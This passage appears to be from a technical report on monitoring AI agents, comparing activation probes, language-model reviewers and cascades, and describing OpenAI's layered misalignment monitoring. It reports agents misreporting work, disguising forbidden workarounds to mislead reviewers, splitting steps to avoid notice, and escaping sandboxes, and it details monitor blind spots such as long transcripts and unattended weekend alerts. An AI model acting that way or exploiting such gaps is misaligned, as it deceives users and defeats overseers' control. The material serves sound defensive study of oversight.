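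The agent's wording can also affect the reviewer's judgement. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra often presented a forbidden workaround as ordinary code reorganisation, while Sol more openly described it as a way to bypass the constraint. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's lower score on those tasks to this difference. Guan and colleagues also found a few cases in training where text in an agent's final answer misled the reviewer. Running several different reviewers and sending their disagreements to a person should catch some of these errors, but each extra reviewer adds to the cost.

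Language models tend to overlook items in the middle of a long text, and AISI got more reliable results when GPT-4.1 checked one message at a time. But a reviewer that checks a 400-message transcript this way has 400 chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless transcript is 1 − 0.999^400, or 33%.

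Single messages also lack context. In the "Access is denied" case, the agent split its work into smaller steps so that no single step looked obviously wrong, and a reviewer would have needed to see the steps together to understand them. Overseers can compromise by dividing a transcript into groups of messages, or by reviewing it whole and then looking more closely at particular passages. Dubois and colleagues say that nobody has established how quickly reliability falls as transcripts get longer.

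A reviewer that reads transcripts one at a time can also miss a pattern spread over many of them, such as the shared message board in the Hugging Face attack. An overseer might have found the board by asking a reviewer to list every place where each agent left a message, then counting the places that appeared in many transcripts. But the overseer would have had to think of asking about messages. Docent's two-step method has the same weakness, because the second step can only group what the first one recorded. Methods that summarise a whole collection start from less specific questions.

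### Where activations could help

Probes save more computation as the number of questions grows, because each probe reuses the same activations, while a reviewer may have to process the whole text again for each question. A probe used as a first screen, as OpenAI's are, can be less accurate than the reviewer and still be useful, as long as it rarely discards a transcript that the reviewer would have caught.

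Activations might also reveal what an agent leaves out of its text. When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing a chain of thought, the model could still do many tasks that earlier models could not do without one. AISI's tests suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to offer this setting to customers, but Astra already writes very little in some ordinary runs. A reviewer of those runs can read only the actions but could still examine the activations. OpenAI lists monitoring activations among the alternatives it is investigating.

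The most informative test of such a probe would use cases that a strong reviewer gets wrong even with the full transcript. The labels for those cases would have to come from something other than reading the text, such as tests in which researchers instructed the agent to misbehave, or tasks that no agent can complete honestly, like the impossible coding problems.

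## Screening every transcript with activation probes

Activation probes need so little computing power that an overseer can use them to screen every token of every run for a known problem. Most published tests of probes are on chat, where probes have performed almost as well as small and medium-sized language models. There is less evidence on agents, and it is less encouraging.

### Building a probe

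An overseer who wants to catch agents that misreport their own work first needs labelled transcripts. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, produced some by giving nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps, with obstacles and temptations. In one run, an agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. A language model compared each agent's reports with what the tools had returned up to that point and labelled the misleading ones. An agent that admitted its failure counted as honest.

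The honest examples used to train a probe should cover the same kinds of task as the false ones, and should include failures that the agent reported accurately. If every false report came from a shopping task and every honest one from a calendar task, the probe could separate the two groups by detecting the shopping task instead of the false report.

Next, the team runs the transcripts through a model and saves the activations at a chosen layer. Zhang and colleagues used GLM-4.7-Flash as the reader model and saved the layer 27 activations for the tokens the agents had written. Researchers usually choose the layer by testing several. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got better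 results by joining the activations from all layers into one long list.

The standard way to fit the weights is logistic regression, the same method as in LASER's classifier. For a token with activation *a*, the score *z* and the probability *p* are:

*z* = *w* · *a* + *b*,  *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*z*).

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to make the average of

−*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

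as small as possible, where *y* is 1 for a bad example and 0 for a harmless one. If a bad example gets a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11 to the loss. At 0.1 it adds 2.3. Most teams also penalise large weights, because several thousand weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly by chance.

Labels cause a further difficulty, because they usually apply to a whole transcript when nearly all its tokens are harmless. Take two transcripts that begin identically, of which only one goes wrong. Ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared beginning, since one of the two labels is "bad". Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the scores over 16 consecutive tokens and then giving each position *t* its own share of the loss:

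share of *t* = *e*^(*z*ₜ ÷ τ) ÷ (sum of *e*^(*z*ₛ ÷ τ) over all positions *s*).

With τ set to 1, as in Anthropic's experiments, and three positions scoring −3, −3 and 2, the last position gets about 99% of the weight. Training then barely penalises the probe for scoring the innocent beginning of a harmful transcript as harmless. In a harmless transcript, the same rule heavily penalises a single confident false alarm. Anthropic's probe caught more attacks with both changes than with either one alone.

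### Finding one bad step in 50,000 tokens

A transcript of 50,000 tokens produces 50,000 scores, which the overseer has to reduce to one. The simplest rules take the mean or the maximum. An attention-weighted rule learns a second list of numbers, *q*, which determines how much each token counts:

transcript score = Σ *e*^(*q* · *a*ⱼ) *z*ⱼ ÷ Σ *e*^(*q* · *a*ⱼ).

Another option is to average the scores in every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average.

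The choice of rule matters a great deal when misconduct occupies a small part of a long transcript. In a toy example with a threshold of 0, each harmless token scores −2 and each token in a 100-token bad step scores 5. The attention-weighted rule gives each token in the bad step as much weight as 55 harmless tokens.

| Rule | Bad step in 1,000 tokens | Bad step in 50,000 tokens | Harmless 50,000 tokens with one stray score of 5 |
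|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Attention-weighted | 4.0 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Highest ten-token average | 5.0 | 5.0 | −1.3 |

The bad step barely changes the mean. The attention-weighted rule works on the short transcript but fails on the long one, because the 49,900 harmless tokens together outweigh the 100 bad ones, even though each bad token gets 55 times the weight of a harmless one. The maximum catches both bad transcripts but also flags the harmless one. If one harmless token in 100,000 gets a high score, the chance that a harmless transcript of 50,000 tokens contains at least one such token is 1 − 0.99999^50,000, or 39%.

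Google DeepMind had the same problem with real data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts and conversations to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They then hid such requests in very long prompts filled with code. The harmless prompts used for comparison averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
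|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, attention-weighted | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe, attention-weighted in training but maximum in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Probe, highest ten-token average (attention-weighted) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe, attention-weighted and trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a reviewer | 6.1% | 0.7% |

A probe that seems to work on short inputs can be useless on long ones, but a better combining rule fixed most of the problem. Training on long prompts also worked, at 22 times the training cost. The experiment covered users misusing a chat model, so it doesn't show how often any of these rules would catch misconduct by an agent.

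For some properties, averaging works better. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for recognising "high-stakes" conversations, in which the text suggests that significant harm could follow. The mean and two kinds of weighted average beat the maximum and a rule similar to the ten-token one, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation. An agent's misconduct can be a single command that deletes a database, or it may be spread over 30 individually ordinary steps that together get round a refusal. A rule that relies on the scores of a few tokens could still catch misconduct spread over many steps, because a model's activations at the last step also reflect the earlier ones, but only if those activations represent the pattern in a form the probe can use.

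To set the threshold, the team scores harmless transcripts and finds the value that only the target share of them exceeds. With 1,000 harmless transcripts and a target of 1%, only ten lie above the threshold, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The harmless set also has to resemble the transcripts the overseer will screen. Under the maximum rule, a transcript of 50,000 tokens has a hundred times as many chances of a stray high score as a chat of 500, so a threshold set on chats would produce far too many false alarms on the longer transcripts.

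### The cost of screening

For an activation of width 5,000, the probe's calculation takes 5,000 multiplications and about as many additions, or 10,000 operations per token. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a reviewer with 10 billion parameters needs about 20 billion. The ratio is

20,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2,000,000.

For the 320 million tokens in the Diplomacy transcripts, the probe would need about 3 trillion operations and the reviewer about 6 million trillion. Published estimates of the difference vary with the design. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use around a million times less computation, and Kramár and colleagues estimate more than 10,000 times less. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe using every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier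 needs 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

All these figures apply only if the agent's activations already exist. If a reader model with 10 billion parameters had to produce them from the transcript, it would need the same 20 billion operations per token as the reviewer. For a single question, the probe would then save only the computation the reviewer uses to write its answer.

A developer can also lose the advantage of probes by discarding the activations. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations take up 500 megabytes for a 50,000-token transcript and would take up 3.2 terabytes for all 6,400 Diplomacy transcripts. Keeping only the probe's scores takes about 100 kilobytes per transcript. But the old scores don't help with a new question that somebody thinks of later, so the developer has to run the stored text through the same version of the model again. Probes therefore save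 compute mainly on problems that the overseer has anticipated.

A thousand probes would need 10 million operations per token, still only 1/2,000 of what the reviewer needs. False alarms become a problem with far fewer probes. Twenty probes, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would together flag 18% of harmless transcripts if their errors were independent. Even one such probe, applied to ten million transcripts, produces about 100,000 false alarms, which a person or another system still has to examine. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, use their probe as a first stage and send the exchanges it flags to a separate classifier.

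### Probes against text-only monitors

The most favourable comparison for probes comes from *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025). The researchers gave harmful requests to open reasoning models whose extra training in mathematics and science had made them less likely to refuse. Each monitor received the request and the chain of thought, and had to predict whether the model would comply. This is hard because a chain of thought may call a request illegal and then lead to detailed instructions anyway.

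The probe used the activations at the end of each sentence. In a small comparison, with 100 training examples and 60 test cases, it beat GPT-4.1 and seven computer-science graduate students. The students who studied the training examples did worse than those who did not. They later said they had relied on superficial cues such as length. One estimated that studying all the examples properly would have taken 20 hours.

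On the full data the probe also had the higher F1 score, shown here for a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Probe | Best text-only monitor in the table of results |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 |
| HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 |

The advantage was less consistent on the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. Text classifiers scored higher on this measure for two of the five models, by 61.1 to 54.2 for one and by a negligible margin for the other.

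These results concern misuse in chat, and the text monitors had to predict the model's answer without seeing it. A reviewer with a finished transcript can read whether the model complied, so the probe's advantage matters most for stopping a run early. Once a model had written 30 or 40 sentences of reasoning, the probe could still predict its response 50 sentences later with an F1 of about 50 to 60. Such a warning, even if often wrong, could be useful when an agent is about to take an irreversible action.

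Probes have done less well when a text monitor can see everything that matters. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes ones, then tested them on six other collections, mostly chat and medical text, with one set of synthetic tool-use dialogues. The average AUROC was above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. If those rates carried over to the 6,400 Diplomacy transcripts, with 64 bad ones among them, the probe would find 28 and the language model 35, each with 63 false alarms. A conversation can also be high-stakes without misuse or misalignment, as when a frightened patient asks a question and both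 the patient and the model behave perfectly.

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with prompted Gemini models across nine kinds of prompt, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models, but in their main results table two language models are ahead, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a weighted error of 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 2.21%. The best probe trained only on shorter inputs reached 2.50%, and the smaller Flash Lite 3.71%. Given the wide error bars, good probes seem to have roughly matched the larger models at a tiny fraction of the cost. Google now runs probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini.

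The average combines results that varied by type of attack, and this variation may matter for agents. In conversations that turned malicious over several turns, the probe that the team selected for further experiments missed 26% of attacks, while Flash missed 14%. The probe also missed 42% of the attacks that another model had disguised as stories, compared with 21% for Flash. The probe did better than Flash on a list of older tricks for getting past safety training, missing 2.4% compared with 8.7%.

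Anthropic's results are similar. Cunningham and colleagues tested an all-layer probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which paid testers had tried to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With each classifier set to flag 0.1% of a large collection of ordinary chats, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. These tests, too, covered misuse in chat, and the team cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens.

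The language models in all four comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so current language-model reviewers are probably stronger. Probes may have improved too, because they use the monitored model's internal representations. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested the Qwen 3 family of open models on spam detection and found that larger models often needed fewer positive examples for a good probe.

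### Deception and tool calls

Activations can in principle add the most when monitoring for deception, because a deceptive model may represent something that it leaves out of its text. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential study of probes for strategic deception, meaning deception that serves one of the model's goals. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which addresses a different question, describes a reproduction of the probe using logistic regression on layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B. The training data pair true statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the threshold comes from 1,000 ordinary chatbot requests.

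The study's tests included role-play, a simulated trader that hides insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Unlike the tests at Google and Anthropic, these scenarios concern misalignment, but they are short and scripted. An overseer can also infer little about the false-positive rate on agents' transcripts from a rate measured on ordinary chatbot requests, because agents' transcripts are longer and full of code and error messages.

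Probes often score very high in this kind of work. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 for probes on models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Its text-only baseline, a classifier that uses word frequencies, scored about 0.44 lower, barely above guessing. This is good evidence that the probes picked up more than vocabulary. It doesn't show that they beat a language model that can follow the conversation, which is the alternative an overseer actually has.

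Zhang and colleagues' results are a better guide to how probes perform on real agent transcripts. The runs averaged 16 turns and came from current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 for outright false claims. It caught 56.8% of the bad transcripts at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%.

In the Diplomacy example, with 64 bad transcripts out of 6,400, the looser threshold would find 36 of them with 127 false alarms. The stricter one would find 12 with 63 false alarms, so halving the false alarms reduces the number of bad transcripts found by two thirds. AUROC doesn't show this tradeoff because it averages over all pairs of harmless and bad transcripts, whereas screening depends on the few harmless transcripts with the highest scores. Evaluations of probes for screening should therefore report recall at a low false-positive rate, and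 preferably at several.

The experiment also can't show that activations reveal more than text. The reader model processed only what the agents wrote and received, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, produced the labels from the same record, so the probe can at best reproduce Gemini's labels.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) of Barclays did use agents' own models, though for a more routine purpose. They took the activations of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B just before each step and averaged them over the last 32 tokens. One probe predicted whether the step needed a tool. Another predicted whether the coming tool call was low-risk (such as looking something up), medium-risk (such as creating a record), or high-risk (such as logging in or messaging an outsider).

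Neither probe detects misuse or misalignment. The scheme rates sending an email as high-risk even when the user asked for it. Tatsat and Shater used keyword lists to assign the risk levels, so an overseer could apply the same lists to the tool call itself before letting it run. The case for using the tool-need probe is stronger, because when an agent fails to check a figure it should have checked, there is no tool call in the log.

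### Too few examples, unfamiliar inputs and the wrong cue

Serious misconduct may be so rare that a developer has only a handful of real cases to train on. Adding many harmless examples, as already described, helps modestly. In tests by Tyagi and Heimersheim with one to ten positive examples, it raised the AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by about 0.05 on average. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by about 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonest answers. With 50 or more positives, the gain in AUROC almost vanished. On spam text messages rather than emails, the added examples slightly lowered recall, so some of the benefit may be specific to the training data.

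Researchers can also create positive examples for training a probe. Zhang and colleagues had few real cases of concealment and evasive wording, so they asked a language model to write paired deceptive and honest dialogues from 12 templates. Too many generated examples can make a probe worse, apparently because it starts to learn the generator's style. Researchers can also get as many positive examples as they want by instructing a model to misbehave, but the model's activations may differ from those when it deceives without being told to.

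More generally, probes often fail on inputs unlike their training data. A fair test is to train a probe on one kind of deception and measure its performance on another. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) does this by training on role-play and testing on insider trading and sandbagging. Even a change of style can matter. To test whether narrow training data causes this fragility, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* retrained its probes on pirate, formal, robotic and poetic versions of the text and tested them on four other styles.

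Overseers can label some of the transcripts they actually screen, an advantage researchers often lack. In the high-stakes experiments, as few as 32 labelled examples from the target collection clearly improved the probe, and with more of them it outperformed the best prompted language model. However, McKenzie and colleagues did not give the language models the same extra training, so the comparison was uneven. An updated model also computes different activations, so the developer has to test the probe again after each update and probably refit it. It is unsettled whether a probe keeps working on a model that has learned to evade it.

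A probe can also perform well in tests by detecting a passage's topic rather than its intent, which is what the overseer cares about. McKenzie and colleagues tested for this with awkward cases. Their probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". It also tended to miss requests for "responsible money laundering", and it gave a request for ways to harass strangers a lower score when the request followed a plan for a holiday in Barcelona. A probe for hacking by agents would fail in the same way if it flagged every run in which an agent was legitimately testing a company's security. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of activation monitors for agents, warns that even a score of 0.998 on the usual measure does not necessarily mean that a monitor has identified malicious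 content.

Probes can confuse topic with intent. The usual remedy is to train them on hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues included questions from security students and requests to review code for weaknesses. In testing, their selected probe still flagged 6.7% of the short hard negatives, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of the same hard negatives, so a carefully trained probe may make this mistake less often than a language model with a general prompt.

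### What the person who receives a flag can see

A probe produces only a number, while a language-model reviewer can quote the suspicious passage and say what is wrong with it. Someone who receives a 50,000-token transcript with a score of 0.97 and no explanation may still have to spend two and a half hours reading it.

If the software keeps the token scores, a reader can use them to find the relevant passage, and the ten-token rule identifies that passage automatically. The scores can also explain some errors. McKenzie and colleagues' attention-weighted probe wrongly gave a low score to a message about a signal jammer. The token-by-token breakdown showed that the word "jammer" had correctly raised the score, but the probe had put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes".

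The token scores don't show which property of the passage the probe responded to. Tatsat and Shater address this by fitting their probes to SAE features, which have human-readable labels. They found that a probe on the raw activations predicted better, but they chose SAE features because a bank's auditors need to see the reasons for a warning. To check those reasons, they set a few of the most important features to zero and observed whether the probe's prediction changed. They point out that this identifies what drove the prediction, but that the agent may have acted for other reasons.

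## Combining probes, reviewers and people

A probe gives a score without reasons, and a language-model reviewer needs a lot of compute to read every transcript. An overseer can combine the two in a cascade, a sequence of checks in which one that uses little compute filters transcripts for one that uses more. The probe scores every transcript, the reviewer reads the ones the probe flags, and people investigate the ones the reviewer flags. How much this helps depends on how accurate each tool is and whether they make the same mistakes.

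### A cascade in numbers

Suppose 100 transcripts in a million are bad. A probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags

0.9 × 100 + 0.01 × 999,900 = 90 + 9,999 = 10,089.

A reviewer with 95% recall and the same false-positive rate then reads those 10,089 and flags

0.95 × 90 + 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 86 + 100 = 186.

| Arrangement | Transcripts the reviewer reads | Alerts for people | Bad transcripts among the alerts | Precision |
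|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe only | none | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Reviewer only | 1,000,000 | 10,094 | 95 | 0.9% |
| Probe, then reviewer | 10,089 | 186 | 86 | 46% |

The reviewer alone would find nine or ten more bad transcripts than the cascade, but people would have to check more than 10,000 alerts to find them. At two and a half hours per transcript, that would take about 25,000 hours, compared with 460 for the cascade. The cascade also cuts the cost of running the reviewer from £330,000 to about £3,300, at the 33p per transcript that AISI paid.

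The cascade misses those nine or ten cases because the reviewer never sees transcripts that the probe has passed as harmless. If the errors are independent, the cascade's recall is the product of its parts' recalls, here 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%. A third check with 95% recall would reduce it to 81%. It therefore makes sense to accept more false positives from the first check. If a looser threshold gave the probe 97% recall at a 5% false-positive rate, the cascade would find 92 bad transcripts, but people would have about 400 more false alarms to check and the reviewer would have five times as much to read.

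The probe in this example is much better than the one Zhang and colleagues tested on agents' transcripts. Their probe caught 18.9% of misleading reports at a 1% false-positive rate. If it chose which transcripts went to the reviewer, the cascade would find only 18 of the 100 bad transcripts, even with a reviewer that catches 95% of the bad ones it reads.

A more precise reviewer would also weaken the case for the probe. If OpenAI's March 2026 monitor read 20 million transcripts, its moderate-severity alerts had a false-positive rate of at most about one in 20,000. In the example, a reviewer with that false-positive rate and 95% recall would raise about 145 alerts without the probe, 95 of them correct. Adding the probe would then save compute but little of people's time, and the overseer would miss about ten more of the bad transcripts. However, the 95% recall is an assumption, and a reviewer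 that rarely raises false alarms may also miss many bad transcripts.

### When both checks make the same mistakes

The figure of 186 assumes that the probe and the reviewer misjudge harmless transcripts independently of each other. This is often unrealistic. For example, the transcript of an authorised security test is full of exploit code, which could mislead both.

The table shows how the cascade's results change as the probe and the reviewer share more false alarms. The 14% row applies if the reviewer does about as well on the probe's false alarms as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on Google DeepMind's hard negatives.

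| Share of the probe's false alarms that the reviewer also flags | False alarms that reach people | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 46% |
| 14% | 1,400 | 6% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.8% |

The reviewer's false-positive rate over the whole collection could be 1% in every row, so testing each tool separately would not reveal the problem. The overseer has to measure the reviewer's false-positive rate on the harmless transcripts that the probe has flagged. The probe would flag only about 100 of 10,000 harmless transcripts, so this test needs a large collection.

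Bad transcripts that both tools miss are harder to notice. If the million transcripts also contained another 100 bad ones of a kind that neither tool detects, the cascade would still produce the same 186 alerts, including the same 86 bad transcripts, but its recall would fall from 85.5% to 43%. The overseer couldn't detect this drop from the alerts, or from a test on known bad transcripts unless somebody had already found examples of the new kind.

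A small language model could do the first check instead of a probe. With the same error rates, it would reduce the number of alerts by just as much, but it would need thousands of times more computation. Two language models reading the same words may well make more of the same mistakes than a reviewer and a probe on the agent's activations would. This is the strongest reason to expect a probe to improve a cascade beyond saving computation.

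### Auditing what the probe passes

To find out what the probe is missing, an overseer can send the reviewer a random share of the transcripts that the probe did not flag. In the example there are 989,911 of these, ten of them bad. A 5% audit has the following effects:

- about 49,500 more transcripts for the reviewer to read
- about 495 more false alarms
- 10 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.475 more bad transcripts found, on average.

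The audit therefore makes the reviewer read almost six times as much and raises the total number of alerts from 186 to about 680, but on average it finds only half of one missed case. It is a very poor way to catch misconduct, and lowering the probe's threshold would be a much better use of the reviewer's time.

The audit helps the overseer estimate how many bad transcripts the probe misses. Each one the audit finds represents about 21 that the probe missed, since 1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 21. If the probe were missing 1,000 transcripts of a new kind that the reviewer could recognise, the audit would find about 48 of them, and the overseer would know that the probe needed retraining.

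If the audit finds nothing, the probe could still have missed up to about 3 ÷ (0.05 × 0.95) = 63 bad transcripts, by the rule of three. With 90 bad transcripts flagged, its recall could be as low as 59%. The limit of 63 doesn't grow with the size of the collection. If the probe flagged 900 bad transcripts out of ten million and a 5% audit again found nothing, the same limit would put its recall above 93%. An overseer with many transcripts can therefore learn much more from a 5% audit than one with few.

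The audit can't reveal transcripts that both tools miss. About five of the 100 such transcripts would enter the audit, and the reviewer would pass all five. People could read part of the audit sample, but about 110 of the nearly 990,000 transcripts are missed cases, so a sample of a thousand would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including one. A check that uses different evidence has a better chance of finding them.

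### OpenAI's four layers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both designed cascades that start with a probe and pass flagged cases to a language model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that both systems deal with misuse and that neither addresses the possibility that a model could learn to evade the probe during training. OpenAI uses a longer cascade to look for misalignment in its own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists four layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response.

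Layer 0 consists of activation probes. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, OpenAI tunes them to catch as many cases as possible, even if that means more false alarms. It also sends a random 5% of the traffic the probes don't flag to the next layer, because it is still evaluating whether they detect unknown forms of misalignment.

Layer 1 is a language-model reviewer that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. NDTV Profit reports that, for the most closely watched traffic, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. An agent can work for a long time between those points, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

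Layer 2 is an agent that investigates the cases the reviewer flags. It can read the suspect's whole history, look up the purpose of an evaluation, and run code in an isolated environment to test what happened. This context should help with the false alarms that probes and reviewers share, because an authorised security test may look like an attack until somebody checks the assignment. OpenAI uses one kind of investigator for security incidents that may need intervention, and another for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

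Layer 3 applies to sensitive work, including evaluations, training runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The security investigator compares the transcript with network logs, other machine records and information from past incidents before deciding whether to alert a person. Other reviewers compare reports across cases to identify recurring failures, which reviewing transcripts one at a time would miss. Where Layer 3 does not apply, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly.

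The system covers all evaluations, tool-using environments and reinforcement learning runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The system also covers all internal Codex traffic and most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

The probes have a smaller role than their place in the list suggests. NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip them and go straight to the reviewer. This exemption has only one source, since Diario TI's account does not mention it. NDTV Profit attributes the exemption to "the sensitivity of the probes" without explaining the phrase. In statistics, sensitivity means recall, so the most natural reading is that probes set to catch nearly everything would flag too much of this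 traffic to be worth running. A probe that flags half of all transcripts saves only half of the reviewer's compute and still misses some bad cases.

If the report is right, OpenAI uses probes where it wants to save compute and sends the reviewer all of the traffic where a miss would be most serious. That would be a sensible division of labour, but it would also mean that the best-known use of interpretability to monitor agents leaves out two of the agents' most important kinds of work.

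### How many alerts people can handle

Even a precise cascade can produce more alerts than a company can answer promptly. If the million transcripts in the example were one day's traffic, and each of the 186 alerts took 20 minutes to handle, the work would take 62 hours a day and require about eight people on eight-hour shifts. Adding the 5% audit would raise that to about 28 people.

When OpenAI has paging switched on, its most urgent alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. But Diario TI reports that false alarms are too frequent to keep paging on around the clock for all workloads. Only frontier training has paging at all hours. Paging is off for internal Codex traffic and runs only in office hours for other traffic.

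Agents can run all week, but a 40-hour working week covers only 24% of that time. An alert at 6 p.m. on Friday would wait 63 hours if nobody checked it until 9 a.m. on Monday. False alarms therefore add to reviewers' work and to the time a real problem can continue. Some critical alerts can already pause an agent's work automatically, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would shift some of the burden of false alarms from the security team to the people whose work the system interrupts.

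The version that OpenAI uses for some of its customers' agents relies even less on OpenAI's staff, because it does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's human reviewers. It can pause a conversation, and businesses can have alerts sent to their own security teams. It does not cover one of the interfaces developers use to reach the models, and it may have less context when OpenAI has promised not to retain a customer's data.

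### What OpenAI reports about its results

OpenAI supports the system with two cases, both reported by the company itself. In one, it replayed the recorded behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The current monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the original breach of Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

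The replay is a fairly easy test, since OpenAI had already studied the incident when it expanded the system. It also has a poor baseline, because the attack began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having any monitor there.

The 30-hour lead is also useful only if someone responds to the alert. The agents were in an evaluation, not in frontier training, so under the paging rules Diario TI describes, an alert at night or on a weekend would not have paged anyone. If it had arrived on a Friday evening, the 30 hours would have run out before Monday morning, unless the system had paused the agents automatically.

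The second case is stronger evidence because it happened live. In September 2026 a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* explains that the model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up a website's network address from its name. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened their containment.

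The September case shows that the cascade can catch a real escape quickly, but it probably doesn't show that probes can. The model was in a training run, and if those runs already skipped Layer 0, the reviewer was the first check. OpenAI also hasn't published detection rates for the system, so an overseer can't use measured rates in the cascade formula.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on its sister models, Terra and Luna, but it had tuned the prompt for Sol. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) stress-tested the monitoring system for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They tested the version in use until 21 July and found gaps in its coverage.

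OpenAI limits how it uses flags from training, to avoid teaching models to hide their misconduct. When a monitor flags a training example, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data, so the model gets no direct reward for avoiding detection. But OpenAI also tracks the number of flags during training and considers it when deciding whether to continue or modify a run, which may leave some indirect pressure to avoid detection. If a developer repeatedly drops the runs with many flags and keeps those with few, it will favour both models that behave well and models that the monitors can't read.

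### Are network logs and access limits more dependable?

A sceptic could argue that an overseer should put less effort into monitoring transcripts and more into controlling what agents can access. A network log records a connection regardless of what the agent wrote about it, and an access limit can block the connection even when no one is watching. Neither requires anyone to infer what the agent intended.

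The argument is strongest where the rule is simple. In an environment with no permitted internet access, any successful outside connection is a breach, so a check for such connections should raise few false alarms. Logs would also add the most to a cascade in these cases, because their errors depend little on the wording that might mislead a reviewer.

Suppose that every bad transcript in the example involved a forbidden connection, that the logs recorded 95% of those connections, and that 2% of the alerts on harmless transcripts coincided with an unexplained connection. Keeping only the alerts that the logs supported would reduce the 186 to about 83, 81 of them on bad transcripts, and raise precision from 46% to 98%.

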